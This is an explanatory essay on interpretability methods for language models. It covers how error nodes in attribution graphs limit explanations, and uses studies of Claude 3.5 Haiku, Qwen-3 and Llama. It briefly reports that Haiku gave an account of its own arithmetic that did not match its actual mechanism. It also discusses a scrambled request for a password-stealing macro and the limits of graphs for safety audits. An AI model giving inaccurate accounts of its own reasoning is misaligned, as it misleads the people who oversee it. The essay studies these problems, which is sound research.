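| Words and contexts | 150 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Every combination | 5,000 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0% |

Going from 100 features to 150 removes the error. Going to 5,000 removes no further error but lowers the penalty by 29%, because one diagonal vector is shorter than the combined length of the two vectors that make it up. Training will therefore favor the largest dictionary if there is room for it. The tanh does not change this, since $\tanh(\sqrt2\,c)$ is always smaller than $2\tanh(c)$. The large dictionary replaces each single-word feature with features for that word in particular contexts. It has 50 for "during", one per context, and nothing in it marks what they have in common.

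The sparsity penalty may explain why no "say during" feature was active on all twelve of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, and why features in larger transcoders tended to be less general. The test doesn't show that the penalty was the cause, and the model itself may produce "during" in several ways. Either way, graphs for two of the prompts can explain the same word through different features, so a reader comparing them may miss any similarity in what the model did. Narrow features are also harder to check because each is active on fewer texts. The extreme case is the memorising transcoder, which has one feature per input.

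Reconstruction error violates Craver's "all and only" standard by omitting relevant details, and feature splitting violates it by including irrelevant ones. If the model would have written "during" in any of the 50 contexts, the context makes no difference to the choice of word, so a feature that combines the word with its context includes an irrelevant detail. Reconstruction error lowers the replacement and completeness scores, but feature splitting does not. A researcher who chose a dictionary by those scores alone would therefore tend to choose one with narrow features.

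Grouping can restore some generality. If a researcher collects the "say during" features into one supernode, the basis of the explanation can be that a particular feature was active, and the link can be that the model tends to write "during" whenever any feature in the group is active. But the name "say during" defines the group by its effect, as "poison" does, so the link is close to true by definition. Defining the group by what activates its members, such as the start of a phrase about a period of time, would make the link a stronger claim that could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses a similar demand in discussing Strevens. If an explanation relies on a generalisation about very different things, it is incomplete until someone accounts for why the generalisation holds of all of them. For "during", that would mean finding what the separate features share, or showing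 that several unrelated causes lead the model to write the word.

How much error to accept in return for broader features depends on what we want from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this question in a second 2025 paper, on explanatory virtues. They draw on Bayesian reasoning, the work of Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch, and accounts of explanation by laws. They treat accuracy as one virtue among several, alongside simplicity and the ability to unify different phenomena, and do not reduce these virtues to a single score. They also ask the field to define simplicity more clearly. The definition matters because the invented dictionary with 5,000 features is simpler than the one with 150 if we count active features, but more than thirty times as complex if we count entries.

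They see promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation of a model to prove a guarantee about its performance with less computation than checking every input. A good explanation yields a short proof and a tight guarantee, so the method favors explanations that are both simple and accurate. It also quantifies the effect of leaving part of the model unexplained, because the proof must allow for the worst that part could do, and the guarantee loosens accordingly. If the worst case is harmless, a researcher can leave that part undescribed and still know that its contents do not matter.

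## When a sketch with a large residual still explains

Researchers can seldom prove that the part they left undescribed is harmless. More often they have an attribution graph in which error nodes supply, say, 40% of the input to the output, and they must decide whether the rest of the graph explains anything. The percentage alone cannot settle this. A transcoder that memorises its inputs has no error on them, yet it reveals nothing about how the model computes its answers. Physiologists, on the other hand, could explain why tetrodotoxin stops a nerve signal, by blocking the flow of sodium, before anyone could describe the pore. A gap does harm only if it undermines the particular claim that someone makes. A claim is reasonably safe from the residual if it meets four conditions:

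1. The residual does not carry the contrast that the claim is meant to explain.
2. The residual lies off the path that the claim describes.
3. The claimed steps survive intervention in the original model.
4. The claim is no wider than the evidence.

### A residual that leaves the contrast alone

On Craver and Kaplan's view, an explanation always concerns a contrast, such as why a word's logit is higher on one prompt than on another. Suppose the logit gets 3 from features and 2 from an error node on prompt A, for a total of 5. On prompt B, which differs in the respect under study, the total is only 2.5. That total could break down in different ways:

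| | Features | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Prompt B if the error stays the same | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Prompt B if the error changes | 2.8 | −0.3 | 2.5 |

If the error stays the same, the features account for the whole difference of 2.5. If it changes, the features account for 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, or 8% of the difference, and the error node accounts for the other 2.3. The error's share on prompt A is 40% in both cases.

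The error's share on prompt B is misleading, because it is 80% when the features explain the whole difference and only about 10% (0.3 out of 3.1 in absolute value) when they explain almost none of it. Someone who averaged the shares over both prompts would prefer the graphs that fail to answer the question.

The same reasoning applies to two possible outputs on one prompt. An error vector $e$ contributes $e^{\top}J\,v_t$ to the logit of token $t$, so its contribution to the gap between $t$ and a rival $t'$ is

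$$e^{\top}J\,(v_t - v_{t'}).$$

An error that adds 2 to both logits favours neither token, however large it looks in the graph.

This arithmetic can attribute a difference to a feature that did not cause it. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on both prompts and reaches the output through one attention head, which gives its position a weight of 0.6 on A and 0.1 on B. Its contribution drops from 3 to 0.5 although the feature hasn't changed. The attention pattern caused the drop, and the graph doesn't explain that pattern, so the contrast is part of the residual even though it doesn't appear in any error node.

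A researcher could also pass this test too easily by choosing a prompt B on which the error happens to stay the same. B has to be the alternative the question is about. To explain why a model refused a request, for example, a researcher should compare that request with a similar harmless one.

### A residual off the claimed path

Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from Jordan's name to basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either route changed the output a lot but affected the other route much less.

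If large error nodes fed the general sports route and none fed the Jordan route, the graph would have low scores but would still explain why the model chose basketball over football. It would not explain why the model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, because that also depends on the general route.

The graph alone can't show that an error is off the path. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so if Jordan's name affected the output partly through something the transcoder missed, the error node would look like an independent source. A researcher can test the claimed steps by suppressing the Jordan features in the original model and recomputing the later layers. This also captures the features' effects through the error, so it helps to determine whether the error is on the path.

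### Steps that survive intervention

An intervention gives the strongest evidence when it produces a specific new answer that was predicted in advance. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a route through features for Texas and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that Haiku works out the state on the way to its answer, whatever the error nodes contain, but not that it uses only this route.

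Other confirmations mean less because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so only predictions about later layers are a real test. These predictions may fail because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the predicted effect, or because a chain of several steps in the graph does not exist in the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also label and group the features before measuring the effects, which keeps them from fitting the labels to the results.

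The size of the intervention matters too. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output meaningfully, so Ameisen and colleagues had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that their experiments capture only part of the mechanisms. If so, a successful intervention shows that the features play the claimed role but not that they play it alone, and error nodes may carry some of the same information. Since the local replacement model's predictions are only moderately accurate on average, each claimed step also needs its own test.

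### Claims no wider than the evidence

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. The estimate depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them, so it is not the probability that a given graph is correct. They also note that the paper presents only successful cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

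The case studies are described as existence proofs, which is an appropriately limited claim. One well-tested graph can show that a mechanism operates on one prompt. Showing that the model usually works this way would require a sample of prompts not selected for success and a rule for counting failures.

### An acronym and an untraceable refusal

The explanation of the acronym "DAG" is sound if the claim is modest. In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG". The intervention results closely matched this structure. For example, features that promote "DA" followed by another letter responded to suppression of both "Digital" and "Analytics".

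Ameisen and colleagues also predicted that extending the intervention past layer 13 would weaken its effect. The "Analytics" features act mostly through groups of features at layer 13 and beyond, and extending the intervention further holds more of these later steps fixed. An explanation that only sounded plausible would not have yielded such a detailed prediction.

One could check the contrast by using the formula above to calculate how much the error nodes favour "DAG" over a rival completion. A large positive number would mean that the letter features are only part of the reason for the choice, but the three routes could still be real.

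The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, so the graph doesn't fully explain how the model uses the whole name. It also doesn't show how language models in general write acronyms, since the interventions cover one prompt and one small model.

The same paper describes a graph that fails to explain why the model refused a request. The user had asked, in scrambled spelling and capitalization, for an office macro to steal passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active where the assistant's reply begins, but the graph doesn't show what activated them. Every route from the request to the refusal passes through error nodes, and the graph has no intermediate step to test.

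The remaining claim is that the model refused because its refusal features were active. This may be true, but as an explanation of why the model refused this request, it is almost as circular as saying that a pill causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

For ordinary requests, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular kinds of harm feed into general "harmful request" features, a link the model seems to have formed during fine-tuning. The model may process the scrambled request in the same way, but for this prompt that is only a how-possibly account. To learn more, one could replace the errors on the scrambled words with errors from a harmless request in similar scrambled spelling. If the refusal disappeared, the errors would carry the contrast between refusing and complying, but we still wouldn't know what they contain.

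### Rhymes planned in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to end the line with "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, activating features for a new word at the same point made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

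The claim that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes therefore rests on the model's own output, so a large residual doesn't undermine it. But the evidence can't show how often Haiku plans, because the researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In each of the other poems, either the model didn't plan, or the transcoder had no features for the planned word and the plan would be in the error nodes.

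*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied planning in the open Qwen-3 models with a two-part definition. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a word causes it to write that word later. It plans backward if the representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits.

The simplest tests needed only one intermediate word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, but the planning features carried only a small share of the influence on the output. According to the paper, much of the rest flows through features that promote "a" and "an" alike. These features help explain why the model writes an article but not why it chooses "an", so most of the influence here has nothing to do with the choice between "a" and "an".

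The interventions were consistent with this reading. Setting the planning features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" where they had been right, and multiplying the features by five greatly improved accuracy where the models had been wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models favour anyway. The explanation therefore covers only the choice of "an". The effects were also much weaker when the researchers froze the other features, which suggests that the planning features act partly through intermediate features that promote an article.

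The couplets gave a mixed result. The researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and activated those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while without intervention they rhymed about 60% of the time. This is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the words written under the intervention did not seem to make it any more likely.

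The residual affects these two findings differently. The switch to a new rhyme shows that the rhyme features matter, whatever else the model represents. The lack of preparation could have another cause, because the intervention changes only features that the transcoder has and that the researchers' search rule finds. They say the rule has only moderate recall, so it misses some rhyme features. If a model stored its plan for the line in directions that the transcoder doesn't capture, the intervention would leave that plan in place. The paper sensibly concludes only that there is no strong backward planning in these couplets, not that the models cannot plan backward.

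A large residual generally weakens negative claims more than positive ones. Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by finding and testing one instance of it, but to show that it is absent, they have to rule it out everywhere, including in the residual, which they have not described.

### Keeping, removing or swapping the residual

Anyone who tests a circuit has to decide what to do with everything outside it, including the error nodes. Suppose again that the features contribute 3 and the error contributes 2 on prompt A. The error might be 2 on every prompt, or 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half.

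| Treatment of the error | Output if the error is always 2 | Output if it is 2 or −2 equally often | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its value | 5 | 5 | The error would stay the same after a change to a feature |
| Set it to zero | 3 | 3 | Zero is a neutral value |
| Set it to its mean | 5 | 3 | The mean is a normal state for the model |
| Take it from a random prompt | 5 | 5 or 1 | Any prompt's error can go with any other prompt's features |

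Keeping the error is the most lenient treatment, since it gives the circuit everything it can't explain. This suits experiments on the circuit's own steps, although in the real model the error would also change when earlier features change. Setting the error to zero is the harshest treatment when the error is constant. Later layers received that constant throughout training, so removing it may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task.

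Using the mean avoids that problem, because it removes only what varies between prompts. But the mean may be a value that never occurs, such as 0 when the actual values are 2 and −2. Resampling takes the value from another prompt, so it uses only values that do occur, but it may combine them with features they never occur with.

How researchers treat the residual can decide whether a circuit passes a faithfulness test. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that measures of circuit faithfulness are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers also state how they treated the residual.

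When comparing two prompts, it makes sense to replace prompt A's error with prompt B's rather than with a random prompt's. In the earlier example, this swap leaves prompt A's total at 5 if the error is the same on both prompts, but lowers it to 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 if the error changes. Setting the error to zero gives 3 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Researchers made a similar swap in the subject–verb agreement study.

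Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses resampling to test a whole explanation. The explanation has to specify which inputs are interchangeable for each part of the model. The tester replaces each part's activation with its activation on an interchangeable input, or on a random input if the part is irrelevant according to the explanation, and then measures how much of the behaviour remains.

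In the acronym example, the three "Digital" features are supposed to matter only because the word begins with D, so replacing their activations with those from a prompt about a "Dynamic" group should still give "DAG". A tester who treated the error nodes as irrelevant would also have to replace their values with ones from random prompts. If the model then failed to give "DAG", the explanation would be incomplete, but the claim about the letter D could still be correct. Causal scrubbing is a good test of whether an explanation is sufficient, but a strict one for an explanation that claims only to identify one cause.

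### Proofs that must allow for the worst

Compact proofs set a stricter standard than the four conditions. Suppose the described part of a model favours the correct answer by 5, and 16 undescribed terms each add or subtract 0.5. If their signs are unrelated, their sum is typically about $0.5\times\sqrt{16}=2$, and the model is nearly always right. In the worst case they add up to −8, so a short proof that allows for this case can't guarantee the answer. A longer proof could work out how the terms combine on each input, but that is close to running the model on every input.

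In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this approach on small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. A main obstacle they identified was "structureless" errors, small discrepancies that have no pattern a proof could use and that compound from one step to the next.

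An explanation can meet the four conditions without supporting a useful proof. The conditions concern what the residual does on the prompts under study, whereas a proof must also cover prompts that nobody has examined. Such a proof is needed to certify that a model never does something, but not to explain why it wrote "an".

### Predicting mistakes without explaining them

A graph can also be useful for prediction even when nobody can read it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect mistakes in the step-by-step reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders, built a graph for each reasoning step, and reduced the graph to statistics such as the number of active features, the average influence of the nodes and the density of the connections. They then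 trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Synthetic true/false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% |
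| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal activations. The results show that the graphs contain information about mistakes that those methods missed. The classifier would still be a poor detector. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logic task were wrong, and catching 95% of those errors would also flag 79% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, that is about 790 false alarms for two mistakes. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for practical use.

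The classifier predicts mistakes but doesn't explain them, because its statistics leave out what the features represent. A barometer likewise predicts storms without helping to cause them. The patterns also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on the school problems, which suggests that it had learned signs typical of arithmetic mistakes rather than signs common to all faulty reasoning. The paper defines the nodes of its graphs as tokens, active features and output logits. The size of the residual matters little for prediction, which requires only that these nodes differ between correct and faulty steps.

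Zhao and colleagues came closer to an explanation when they examined a single mistake. For the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the signal to a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 7 and got the correct answer of 147. This supports the narrow claim that the feature led the model to multiply too early on this problem. They corrected one other mistake by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. Two cases are too few to show that most mistakes have such simple causes.

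### Whether such graphs mislead

A critic could accept the four conditions and still think that graphs with large residuals do more harm than good because they look complete, especially when simplified diagrams leave out the error nodes. They can also be quick to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in less than ten minutes. If the method satisfies its users on about a quarter of the prompts and they publish only the successes, readers will overestimate how much it explains. Craver's warning about the illusion of understanding would then apply to the diagram as a whole, even if every label in it were accurate.

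One reply is that a partial description of what the model does is better than a complete but inaccurate one. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That account has every step, but it doesn't match the graph, which shows two parallel routes that interventions supported.

This reply applies to graphs that show their error nodes, but the critic mostly objects to simplified diagrams that omit them. Researchers could answer the objection by stating, next to each diagram, the contrast being explained and the share of it that comes from error nodes. They can calculate this share from graphs they already have. Readers would then know whether the omitted part matters to the question, which they can't learn from a completeness score for the whole graph.

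The objection remains strong when someone uses a graph to argue that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, and that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that there is none. For example, the graph was emptiest for the scrambled request, the kind of unusual input an auditor would most want to understand.
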